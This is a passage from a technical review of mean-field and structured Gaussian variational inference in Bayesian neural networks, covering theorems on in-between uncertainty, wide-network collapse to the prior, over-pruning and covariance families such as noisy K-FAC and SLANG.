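Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways an approximation can fail. The family of distributions may contain nothing whose predictions resemble those of the true posterior, or it may contain a good approximation that variational training does not select. Much of the disagreement about mean-field networks comes from treating evidence about one failure as evidence about the other.

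### One hidden layer

The simplest network that is not linear has one layer of hidden units between input and output:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)+b,\qquad a_i(x)=\sum_d u_{id}x_d+v_i,\qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a).$$

The function $\psi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation function. Take a straight line through the origin, two points $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of it, and a point $r$ on the line that is closer to the origin than both. Foong and colleagues prove that every factorised Gaussian over the weights satisfies

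$$\mathbb V[f(r)]\le \mathbb V[f(p)]+\mathbb V[f(q)].$$

The same inequality holds on any line that crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at right angles, with "closer" now meaning closer to the plane. If the predictive variance is 0.01 at two clusters of training data on opposite sides of the origin, it cannot exceed 0.02 in the gap between them, however wide the gap is. Foong and colleagues call the uncertainty missing from the gap "in-between uncertainty".

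The proof splits the variance according to whether it comes from the outgoing weights $w$ or the incoming weights $u,v$:

$$\mathbb V[f(x)]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb V[f(x)\mid u,v]\big]+\mathbb V\big[\mathbb E[f(x)\mid u,v]\big].$$

For fixed incoming weights, independence implies that the variance inside the first term is $\sum_i\mathbb V[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathbb V[b]$. Each $\psi(a_i)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex. Sums and averages of convex functions are convex, so the first term is convex, and on a line segment it never exceeds the larger of its endpoint values.

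The other term equals $\sum_i\mathbb E[w_i]^2\,\mathbb V[\psi(a_i(x))]$ and need not be convex. But along the line, the mean of $a_i$ changes linearly, and the variance of $a_i$ is the same at equal distances on either side of the origin. Foong and colleagues show that a unit whose mean rises towards $q$ contributes no more variance at $r$ than at $q$, and a unit whose mean rises towards $p$ contributes no more at $r$ than at $p$. Adding the contributions of all units gives the bound.

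The proof requires the weights leaving different hidden units to be independent, but weights leaving the same unit may depend on one another and need not be Gaussian. The proof does not depend on the prior or the optimiser, so changing them cannot restore the missing uncertainty.

A small example shows what correlation would add. Suppose a network with one input has three hidden units, $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, with outgoing weights $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, where $s$ is the same standard Gaussian variable in all three. The output is then $s$ times a tent-shaped function that peaks at $x=0$ and falls to zero at $\pm1$. The factorised counterpart has independent weights with the same variances of 1, 4 and 1.

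| Input | Variance, correlated weights | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x=1$ | 0 | 8 |

Without correlations, the contributions of the three units can only add up. They cannot cancel at $x=1$.

Foong and colleagues prove a stronger limit for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during prediction and treats the spread of the predictions as model uncertainty. If dropout does not remove inputs, the incoming weights are not random, so the second term disappears and the whole variance is convex. The variance anywhere on a line segment is then at most the larger of the variances at its endpoints. If dropout also removes inputs, the variance at the origin is still at most the largest variance among any set of points surrounding it.

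Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex predictive variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked whether the true posterior of a one-layer network shows in-between uncertainty. They trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space and compared them with two references, HMC with 250,000 samples and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and in regression its posterior has an exact formula. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

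Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accept the theorem but dispute how much follows from it. It covers only certain lines, so shifting or rotating the inputs changes where it applies. It also becomes weak when the inputs have many dimensions. Foong and colleagues bound the variance inside a cube centred on the origin by the sum of the variances at its corners, but a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows a variance inside of up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. For classification, the theorem limits the variance of each output score but not of the final decision. These objections are correct, but Foong and colleagues also found too little in-between uncertainty on lines the theorem does not cover, which joined random clusters in five dimensions.

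### What a second hidden layer makes possible

With two hidden layers, the theorem no longer holds. For any continuous function $g$ and any continuous non-negative function $h$ on a bounded, closed region, Foong and colleagues construct a factorised Gaussian whose predictive mean and variance are as close as desired to $g$ and $h$, respectively.

1. Make the variances of the weights in the first two layers so small that the inputs to the second hidden layer are nearly deterministic functions of $x$.
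2. Choose the means of those weights so that one unit in the second hidden layer computes $g(x)-\min g$ and another computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$. An ordinary network with enough hidden units can do this to any accuracy.
3. Set the first unit's outgoing weight to almost exactly 1, the other's to a standard Gaussian number $w$, and the output bias to $\min g$.

The output is then approximately $g(x)+w\sqrt{h(x)}$, which has mean $g$ and variance $h$. All of its randomness comes from one weight, so the predictions at different inputs rise and fall together. The theorem guarantees the mean and variance at each input, but not how predictions at different inputs are related.

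A similar construction works for dropout. Two identical units with outgoing weights of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel unless dropout removes exactly one of them, which supplies the randomness. The construction fails if dropout also removes inputs. With a single input unit and a dropout rate of 5%, the network ignores its input 5% of the time, so if the standard deviation at two input values is below $\epsilon$, the mean predictions there can differ by at most about $12.6\,\epsilon$.

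### Training loses the gap

Foong and colleagues then tested which distributions training selects. They used the two-cluster data again, with networks of one to ten hidden layers of 50 units each. At 300 points on the line between the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the Gaussian process by that of the variational posterior. A ratio above 1 means the variational posterior is overconfident. Between the clusters, mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten, and depth did not help. At the clusters, both were somewhat underconfident. Mean-field inference makes the same two errors in linear regression.

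A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence in the gap but made the underconfidence at the data worse, especially in deeper networks. HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues could not be confident that HMC had converged for deeper networks, so the only reference there was the Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

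Foong and colleagues tested whether the failure comes from the optimiser or from the ELBO itself by starting training from a good solution. They fitted a network with two hidden layers directly to the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including across the wide gap in the data. Then they moved from this objective to the ELBO in steps of 10% and trained for another 100,000 iterations on the ELBO alone. The in-between uncertainty disappeared. A badly chosen model does not explain the result, because they had drawn the data from the Gaussian process prior and fixed the noise at its true value.

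The two terms of the ELBO may explain this. The expected log-likelihood depends only on predictions at the training inputs. If two variational posteriors make the same predictions there, their ELBOs differ only in the KL term, so the ELBO does not directly reward a correct variance in the gap. The construction with two hidden layers also needs many nearly deterministic weights, which make the KL term large. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term, so 2,500 such weights add about 10,000.

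Foong and colleagues also showed a practical drawback in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. They used a naval propulsion dataset with 14 input features. Each model started with five random examples and then, 50 times, added the example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data after these additions. Always predicting the average would score about 1.

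| Method | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, chosen | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds, but for the shallow mean-field network it was much worse than choosing at random. With that network, the method kept selecting examples from clusters far from the origin, where many were already labelled, and never from the clusters nearest the origin, where the network's variance was lowest.

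However, Farquhar (2022) argues in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that existing active-learning experiments are an imperfect test of a posterior, because difficulties unrelated to its quality can distort the comparison. Here, though, the direct comparison on the two-cluster data agrees with the active-learning results.

### How independent matrices produce correlations

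Farquhar, Smith and Gal defend factorised posteriors in deep networks with two hypotheses. The Weight Distribution Hypothesis is that for any network with a full-covariance posterior, some deeper network with a factorised posterior makes similar predictions. The True Posterior Hypothesis is that in any sufficiently deep and wide network, some factorised posterior approximates the true posterior's distribution over outputs to any desired accuracy.

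They study the Weight Distribution Hypothesis by removing the activation functions. Two layers with weight matrices $A$ and $B$ then act as a single layer with the product matrix $M=BA$. Even if every entry of $A$ and $B$ is independent, the entries of $M$ are not, because they share factors. For two-by-two matrices,

$$m_{11}=b_{11}a_{11}+b_{12}a_{21},\qquad m_{12}=b_{11}a_{12}+b_{12}a_{22}.$$

Both entries contain $b_{11}$ and $b_{12}$, so

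$$\operatorname{Cov}(m_{11},m_{12})=\mathbb V[b_{11}]\,\mathbb E[a_{11}]\,\mathbb E[a_{12}]+\mathbb V[b_{12}]\,\mathbb E[a_{21}]\,\mathbb E[a_{22}].$$

Suppose every entry of $A$ and $B$ has mean 1 and variance 0.25. Each entry of $M$ then has variance 1.125, and the covariance above is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.44. Two entries in the same column have the same correlation because they share entries of $A$. Entries on a diagonal, such as $m_{11}$ and $m_{22}$, share no entries of $A$ or $B$ and are uncorrelated. Multiplying by a third matrix of the same kind mixes the rows and gives the diagonal entries a correlation of 0.17. Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that with three or more factorised matrices, every pair of entries of the product can be correlated. The correlations depend on the means, and if all the means are zero, the covariances vanish.

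A product of two factorised weight matrices can represent correlations between weights that a single factorised layer cannot. In the two-weight regression example, the true posterior gives low predictive variance for inputs with $x_1=x_2$ and high variance in the perpendicular direction. A linear network with one hidden unit reproduces this pattern if its incoming weights are fixed close to 1 and $-1$ and its outgoing weight $b$ is a standard Gaussian. Its output is approximately $b(x_1-x_2)$, so its variance is nearly zero when $x_1=x_2$ and large when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs.

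Farquhar and colleagues show that products of three factorised matrices include the matrix Gaussians, a common structured family. This doesn't fully establish the Weight Distribution Hypothesis, and they don't expect such products to attain every covariance matrix. Three factorised 100 by 100 matrices have 60,000 parameters, whereas a full-covariance Gaussian over one matrix of that size has about 50 million.

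For networks with activation functions, Farquhar and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any given input, so each draw of the weights gives a "local" product matrix there. They prove a version of the correlation result for activations that are non-zero everywhere, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the local product matrices showed correlations, and the distributions of their entries had several peaks in 12 of the 20 cases inspected.

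Even a complete proof of the Weight Distribution Hypothesis would not establish that mean-field uncertainty is faithful. A deeper network has a different prior over functions from a shallow one, and so a different true posterior. Its factorised posterior could imitate the shallow network's full-covariance posterior without matching the deeper network's true posterior.

The True Posterior Hypothesis addresses this, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of it for two hidden layers. Their result extends that of Foong and colleagues from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution, but still treats each output at each input separately. They note that the network may need to be arbitrarily wide, and that the required weights may have a very low ELBO, so variational training may not find them.

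### Comparison with HMC samples

Farquhar and colleagues therefore looked for nearly factorised regions in true posteriors. They used networks with about 1,000 weights on a task with two interlocking crescents of points, and adjusted the width at each depth to keep the number of weights constant. For each depth they ran HMC 20 times, collecting 1,000 samples per run. They fitted a mixture of up to four Gaussians to the samples and used the dominant component, which had a full covariance matrix, to describe one mode of the posterior. Then they replaced that component with the factorised Gaussian that minimises the variational KL divergence.

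The KL divergence from the full Gaussian to the factorised one was large for shallow networks and fell quickly with depth. A second measure, based on the distance between samples, followed the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that deeper networks have modes in which the weights are approximately independent, as Hinton and van Camp had hoped in 1993.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues started each chain at the solution of a mean-field network, so the chains explored regions that mean-field training already favours. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 samples of about 1,000 weights is also nearly singular. In the deepest ReLU networks, the accuracy of the HMC samples fell from about 99% to 75%, which suggests that the chains had not sampled the posterior well.

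A more basic problem is that the KL divergence between distributions over weights is a poor guide to predictions. In the linear regression example with data along one direction, this divergence falls from 3.9 nats with two weights to 1.1 nats with 1,024, even though the mean-field predictive variance for familiar inputs becomes much less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues tested for in-between uncertainty by training mean-field networks on two clusters of 750 points with a single input. A network with one hidden layer showed no in-between uncertainty, while one with three hidden layers showed some, though less than HMC. For this demonstration they used a temperature of 65, chosen by searching between 0.1 and 100, so the result doesn't show that the unmodified ELBO would also produce in-between uncertainty.

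### Benchmarks for deep networks

If independence seriously harms deep networks, structured posteriors should score better on standard tasks. Farquhar and colleagues first tested this with full-covariance Gaussians on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, using networks with four units per hidden layer. The full-covariance posterior had a better NLL with one hidden layer, but the factorised posterior matched it in deeper networks. Because many full-covariance runs failed to train, Farquhar and colleagues reported only the best 10 of 100 runs for each method.

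For larger networks they relied mainly on SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training. The factorised and low-rank versions had indistinguishable NLLs on CIFAR-100 at every depth tested. They also collected published results on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

| Network | Method | Covariance | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
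| ResNet-18 | VOGN | factorised | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | matrix Gaussian | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | factorised | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | factorised | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues interpret these results as similar. That is fair for accuracy, but the low-rank SWAG posterior had about half the calibration error of the factorised one on both networks. The VOGN and Noisy K-FAC rows differ in training algorithm as well as covariance. On CIFAR-10, the low-rank version had lower NLL and ECE on two of three networks and higher on the third. Correlations thus made a modest and inconsistent difference to benchmark scores.

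SWAG is also a weak test of variational inference. Its factorised version estimates each weight's variance from the spread of values the weight takes during SGD, whereas a mean-field variational posterior approximates the much smaller variance the weight has when all the others are known. The SWAG comparison would therefore not reveal a failure caused by this smaller variance.

The more recent *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares mean-field inference with HMC across several architectures and also questions the belief that mean-field posteriors are generally too restrictive. For networks with one hidden layer, HMC outperformed mean-field inference only in accuracy. But the paper disputes that HMC is a gold standard for such networks, which makes its results hard to use as evidence of how faithful mean-field inference is to the true posterior.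 A small difference between the two methods could mean that both approximate it well or that both approximate it poorly.

Farquhar's later thesis makes a narrower case for depth. He argues that richer distributions over weights may be misguided for predictive tasks but matter in transfer and continual learning, where the posterior from one dataset becomes the prior for the next.

### Very wide networks

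Width matters for a different reason. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, study the best possible mean-field posterior, the one that maximises the ELBO, as the number of hidden units $M$ in each layer grows. For one hidden layer, with $D$ inputs and a single output, their network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{i=1}^M w_i\,\varphi(z_i),\qquad z_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_d u_{id}x_d+v_i,$$

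where $\varphi$ is the activation function. Every weight and bias has a standard Gaussian prior, and the factor $1/\sqrt M$ keeps the prior variance of the output stable as the network grows. Their main theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth under these conditions:

- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\varphi(-z)=-\varphi(z)$, and its slope never exceeds some fixed limit. The tanh and linear functions qualify. A more general version of the theorem also covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant.
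- The likelihood is Gaussian, with the same noise variance for every observation.
- The dataset stays fixed while the width grows.

As the network width $M$ goes to infinity, the predictions of any optimal mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior, whereas the true posterior's predictions converge to those of a Gaussian process conditioned on the data. For Student's t and logistic likelihoods, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the output converge to their prior values, and they conjecture full convergence.

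The proof for the average prediction of a network with one hidden layer is short.

1. Because weights in different layers are independent, the mean output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i\mathbb E[w_i]\,\mathbb E[\varphi(z_i)]$.
2. Because $\varphi$ is odd, $\mathbb E[\varphi(z_i)]$ is zero if all the weights and biases into unit $i$ have mean zero. To change the mean output, $q$ must therefore move the means of both the incoming and the outgoing weights away from zero.
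3. The KL divergence from the prior is at least half the sum of the squared means. If the slope of $\varphi$ is at most 1, this gives
$$\big|\mathbb E[f(x)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$
4. The optimal $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL divergence therefore cannot exceed the improvement in expected log-likelihood, which has a ceiling that does not depend on $M$.

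Moving the average prediction at the origin from 0 to 1 thus adds at least $\sqrt M$ nats to the KL term, which is 10 nats with 100 hidden units and 1,000 nats with a million. The possible improvement in fit stays the same as the network widens, so the added KL eventually exceeds it. Coker and colleagues prove a similar bound for the variance. With a Gaussian likelihood, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance at the training inputs, so the actual improvement in fit shrinks to zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with it.

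A posterior with correlations between layers can move the mean output away from zero while its KL divergence from the prior stays bounded as the network widens. With a linear activation and width $M$, the output at $x=0$ is $\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i w_i v_i$. If $q$ keeps every mean at zero and every variance at 1 but gives each pair $(w_i,v_i)$ a correlation of $1/\sqrt M$, the mean output is 1. The KL divergence is then $-\frac M2\log(1-\frac1M)$, which approaches half a nat as $M$ grows.

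Correlations within a layer do not stop the average prediction from returning to the prior in a network with one hidden layer and an odd activation. Step 1 requires independence only between layers, and steps 2 and 3 work for any Gaussian over the incoming weights. The result therefore holds even if $q$ has a full covariance matrix for each layer, provided that the layers are independent of each other. Many structured posteriors have this form.

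The theorem concerns the infinite-width limit, and ordinary networks may be far from it. The bounds guarantee a return to the prior only when $N^{L+1}/M$ is small, for $N$ training examples, $L$ hidden layers and $M$ units per layer. With 1,000 examples, that requires far more than a million units for one hidden layer and far more than a billion per layer for two. In the experiments of Coker and colleagues, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points with outputs of $-1$ and $+1$, the mean prediction of a network with one hidden layer was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000. On two small UCI datasets and several synthetic ones, tanh networks fitted the data worse as they became wider.

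These results explain how a good factorised posterior can exist without being the one that maximises the ELBO. As networks widen, the constructions of Foong and colleagues and of Farquhar and colleagues become more accurate, while the optimum of the ELBO moves towards the prior. A better optimiser would only find this optimum more reliably.

### ReLU networks and rescaling the KL term

Coker and colleagues prove that the theorem fails for ReLU, which is not odd. Under the prior, the average output of a ReLU unit is positive and depends on the input. Giving each outgoing weight a mean of $1/\sqrt M$ adds this average to the predictions and adds only half a nat in total to the KL term, whatever the width $M$. For one hidden layer, the added function is proportional to $\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2/D}$, which is bowl-shaped and centred on the origin. Coker and colleagues built a dataset that matches this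 function, and a ReLU network with about four million hidden units fitted it.

This shows that the theorem needs its condition on the activation function, but it offers little reassurance about ReLU networks in practice. On the two-point dataset, the very wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. On other datasets, only some ReLU networks moved towards the prior as they widened, but the fit to the data worsened in every case.

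Practitioners often shrink the KL term to improve mean-field networks, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may counteract the excessive penalty for moving away from the prior. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) support the practice theoretically in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, showing that in very wide networks with two layers of weights, the likelihood and the KL term balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to hidden units. Rescaling lets the network learn, but the objective is then no longer the ELBO of the original model, so a better fit does not show that the approximation is closer to that model's true posterior.

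### Over-pruning

The KL term can also cause training to prune hidden units, as *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) describes. The posteriors of many output weights shrink to a narrow spike at zero. The hidden units feeding those weights then have no effect on the output, so their incoming weights can return to the prior without worsening the fit.

Silencing a unit with many inputs can lower the KL penalty. Suppose a unit receives 784 inputs, one per pixel of an MNIST digit, and keeping each incoming weight informative adds 0.05 nats to the penalty. The total is then about 39 nats, whereas silencing the unit with one output weight of standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1. The unit stays active only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than the difference, about 35 nats.

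According to Coker and colleagues, over-pruning increases with the number of surplus parameters and harms performance, so simpler models without pruning often do better. A network that returns to the prior in the infinite-width limit has the prior's full predictive variance everywhere, even at the training data. Over-pruning affects uncertainty differently, because a pruned unit contributes almost nothing to the output and so adds almost no variance, and the network behaves like a smaller one.

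### Interchangeable hidden units

Some of the penalty for moving a variational posterior away from the prior comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. A layer of $M$ units therefore has $M!$ equivalent arrangements, and the true posterior has a copy of every mode for each of them. A factorised Gaussian has a single peak and usually fits only one copy.

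To show when this matters, Ober fitted a Gaussian to the symmetric true posterior of a one-weight model. At two of three settings, its predictions were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. At the third, much of the Gaussian's probability lay where the true posterior had little, and its predictions were clearly wrong.

Averaging $q$ over all the arrangements removes the mismatch. The averaged distribution makes the same predictions as $q$, so it has the same expected log-likelihood, but its KL divergence from the prior is never higher and can be lower by up to $\log M!$, which is about 148 nats for 50 hidden units. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) traces some of the failures of mean-field networks to this gap. The gap vanishes when $q$ equals the prior, which is already symmetric, so the ordinary mean-field ELBO is biased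 towards posteriors close to the prior. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reviews this work and attributes both underfitting and collapse to the prior partly to these repeated modes.

This fits Coker and colleagues' result, because averaging over arrangements creates the correlations between layers that their factorised posterior lacks. Suppose half the hidden units have positive means for both bias and outgoing weight, and the other half have negative means for both. In the averaged distribution, each unit's bias and outgoing weight have zero means but are positively correlated.

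Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a training method in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*. They prove that the averaged posterior fits the true posterior strictly better, and train it using the usual ELBO with a modified KL term. In their experiments, this reduced the bias caused by the symmetries and improved both the predictions and the ELBO.

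## Gaussian posteriors with matrix and low-rank covariance

Several families of Gaussian posterior lie between the factorised one and the one with an unrestricted covariance matrix, which is too large to store. Each assumes that the covariance matrix has a particular structure and stores only the parameters needed to describe it, so its usefulness depends on whether the true posterior has the same structure.

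### One covariance for rows and one for columns

Let a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs have an $m$ by $n$ weight matrix $W$, so that row $i$ holds the weights leaving input $i$ and column $j$ holds the weights entering output $j$. Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, give the whole matrix a matrix-variate Gaussian distribution. It has a mean matrix $M$, an $m$ by $m$ covariance $U$ for the rows and an $n$ by $n$ covariance $V$ for the columns. Stacking the columns of $W$ into one long vector gives an ordinary Gaussian with covariance $V\otimes U$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. In terms of single weights,

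$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_{ij},w_{kl})=U_{ik}\,V_{jl}.$$

To sample, one draws an $m$ by $n$ matrix $E$ of standard Gaussian numbers and sets

$$W=M+U^{1/2}E\,V^{1/2}.$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, $U$ and $V$ have 500,500 free parameters each. The total of 1,001,000 is close to the 1,000,000 variances of a factorised posterior, yet every weight can now correlate with every other. Sampling outputs instead of weights still takes little compute. For a single input $a$, written as a row vector, the outputs follow $\mathcal N\big(aM,\,(aUa^\top)V\big)$, so all inputs share the covariance $V$, scaled by the number $aUa^\top$ for each input.

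In linear regression with several outputs that share the same inputs and noise level, the true posterior is a matrix-variate Gaussian with $U=\Sigma$ and $V=I$. The columns of the weight matrix are independent, and each has covariance $\Sigma$. A matrix-variate approximation therefore avoids the errors caused by assuming that all weights are independent.

The pattern is more restrictive in a hidden layer. If the weights from inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of $-0.9$ for one unit, they have the same correlation for every unit. But ReLU units switch off on different data points, so the data constrain different combinations of weights for different units.

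Louizos and Welling made $U$ and $V$ diagonal to avoid the memory and computation that full matrices need, which leaves 2,000 variance parameters for the layer. The variance of $w_{ij}$ is then $u_iv_j$. They describe this sharing as introducing correlations between weights, but a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance is factorised even when its variances share parameters.

The dependence in their network comes from a further device, pseudo-data. Each layer learns a few artificial input vectors, the rows of a matrix $\tilde A$, and the outputs $\tilde B$ that go with them. They then condition the layer's weights on $\tilde AW=\tilde B$. For fixed pseudo-data, this changes the row covariance from $U$ to

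$$U-U\tilde A^\top\big(\tilde AU\tilde A^\top\big)^{-1}\tilde AU.$$

Conditioning removes the variance along each pseudo-input and leaves it large in other directions. A posterior fitted to inputs that lie in a few directions should have this shape. With $P$ pseudo-inputs and layers of width $D$, the computation per example grows as $D^2+P^3$, so a small $P$ adds little computation.

On nine of ten UCI regression datasets, Louizos and Welling's method had a better test log-likelihood than Graves's factorised posterior. The exception was naval propulsion, where it scored 2.46 against 3.73 (higher is better). On MNIST, their network with three hidden layers of 150 units misclassified 1.18% of digits, compared with about 1.42% for a network of the same size trained with Kingma and colleagues' variational dropout. Louizos and Welling attribute the gains in small networks to the pseudo-data, which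 also shift the average prediction. Their results therefore do not isolate the effect of correlated weights.

### Reading the covariance from the curvature of the loss

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, fit full row and column covariances. They start from a property of the Gaussian that maximises the ELBO, which is that its precision matrix equals the average curvature of the negative log posterior,

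$$\Lambda=-\mathbb E_q\big[\nabla^2\log p(D\mid W)+\nabla^2\log p(W)\big].$$

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is an optimiser that speeds up training by estimating curvature, which is also what a Gaussian posterior needs for its covariance. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product $a\,g^\top$ of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ with respect to its output. K-FAC treats $a$ and $g$ as independent, so the layer's curvature per example becomes $G\otimes A$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$. Noisy K-FAC, a variational method built on this optimiser, repeats four steps.

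1. Draw the weights from the current matrix-variate Gaussian.
2. Compute gradients at those weights and update running averages of $A$ and $G$.
3. At intervals, invert the two matrices after adding a multiple of the identity to each.
4. Move the mean along the gradient, multiplied on one side by the inverse of $A$ and on the other by the inverse of $G$.

With $N$ examples and prior variance $\eta$, the covariance is

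$$\frac1N\Big(G+\frac{c}{\pi}I\Big)^{-1}\otimes\big(A+\pi c\,I\big)^{-1},\qquad c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\eta}},$$

where $\pi$ is a scalar that divides the prior's contribution between the two factors. The largest matrices to invert are 1,000 by 1,000 instead of a million by a million.

Adding the prior's precision to the curvature gives $N(G\otimes A)+\eta^{-1}I$, which is not a Kronecker product. The formula approximates it by splitting the prior between the factors, which creates extra cross terms that can make the posterior too narrow. Suppose $N=10{,}000$, $\eta=1$ and $\pi=1$, and consider a direction in which the layer's inputs never vary, so that $A$ has an eigenvalue of 0 there, paired with an eigenvalue of 1 in $G$. The exact sum gives a precision of 1, which comes entirely from the prior. The factored formula gives $10{,}000\times1.01\times0.01=101$, so the posterior variance is about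 100 times too small in a direction that the data never constrained. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) avoids this split by writing the covariance in the eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$, where the prior adds $\eta^{-1}$ to each product of eigenvalues.

Zhang and colleagues compared the predictive variances of their posteriors with those of HMC. They trained on 20 examples from each of eight UCI datasets, computed variances for 100 other examples, and measured their Pearson correlation with the HMC variances over ten trials. The factorised posterior reached correlations between 0.32 and 0.92. The matrix-variate posterior did better on all eight datasets, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.96. On the power plant data, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.83. A version that also links the weights of adjacent layers did slightly better again on seven datasets, reaching 0.85 on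 the power plant data.

This is better evidence of faithful uncertainty than a test score, but a Pearson correlation stays the same if all the variances are 20 times too large. It shows that the matrix-variate posterior is better at identifying which inputs are more uncertain, but not whether its error bars have the right width. Better variances also did not reliably help in active learning. On the concrete dataset, even HMC had a higher error with actively selected examples (11.5) than with random ones (10.6).

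The gains in accuracy depended on what else regularised the network. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, noisy K-FAC reached 85.5%, against 82.7% for a factorised posterior fitted in a similar way and 82.4% for ordinary K-FAC. With data augmentation and batch normalisation, noisy K-FAC reached 92.0% and ordinary K-FAC 92.1%.

Except for the version that links adjacent layers, these posteriors treat the layers as independent, so they are still subject to the return to the prior that Coker and colleagues found in very wide networks.

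### A few shared directions

A low-rank plus diagonal covariance has the form

$$S=VV^\top+D,$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $V$ now has one row per weight and $k$ columns. To sample, one draws $k$ standard Gaussian numbers $z$ and one number $\epsilon$ per weight, and sets $w=\mu+Vz+D^{1/2}\epsilon$. Each column of $V$ is a direction in which many weights move together, and $D$ adds independent noise to each.

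Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Efficient Low Rank Gaussian Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, apply this form to each layer in a method known as ELRG, and they find a cheap way to sample it. Reshape each column of $V$ into an $m$ by $n$ matrix $V_l$. For an input $a$, the layer's output is

$$b=aM+\sum_{l=1}^k z_l\,aV_l+\text{noise},$$

where the noise in output $j$ is independent with variance $\sum_i a_i^2d_{ij}$. Sampling an output takes $k+n$ random numbers and $k+2$ multiplications of a vector by a matrix. The KL term needs the determinant of $S$, which reduces to that of a $k$ by $k$ matrix.

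Tomczak and colleagues scaled the method to deep feed-forward and convolutional networks. Adding low-rank terms improved predictions in both small and large networks when the diagonal had a single constant value. When the diagonal had a separate learned variance for each weight, the low-rank terms helped only in small networks, so the more flexible posterior often predicted worse.

One of the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) posted with the paper reports a possible explanation from the authors' reply, that a constant diagonal stops the variances from settling close to those of the prior. The same reviewer questioned whether ELRG's uncertainty was better than mean-field inference's, because ELRG's predictions on unfamiliar inputs were less uncertain and mean-field inference seemed to have the better ECE. Another reviewer asked for an HMC reference to judge how uncertain the predictions should be.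 The paper therefore shows that correlations can improve predictions, but it does not establish that they make the uncertainty more faithful.

### Low rank in the precision instead

Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, use a low-rank plus diagonal matrix for the inverse of the covariance:

$$S^{-1}=UU^\top+D,$$

where $U$ has $L$ columns and covers all the weights of the network, so weights in different layers can be correlated. Algebra turns this into

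$$S=D^{-1}-D^{-1}U\big(I+U^\top D^{-1}U\big)^{-1}U^\top D^{-1}.$$

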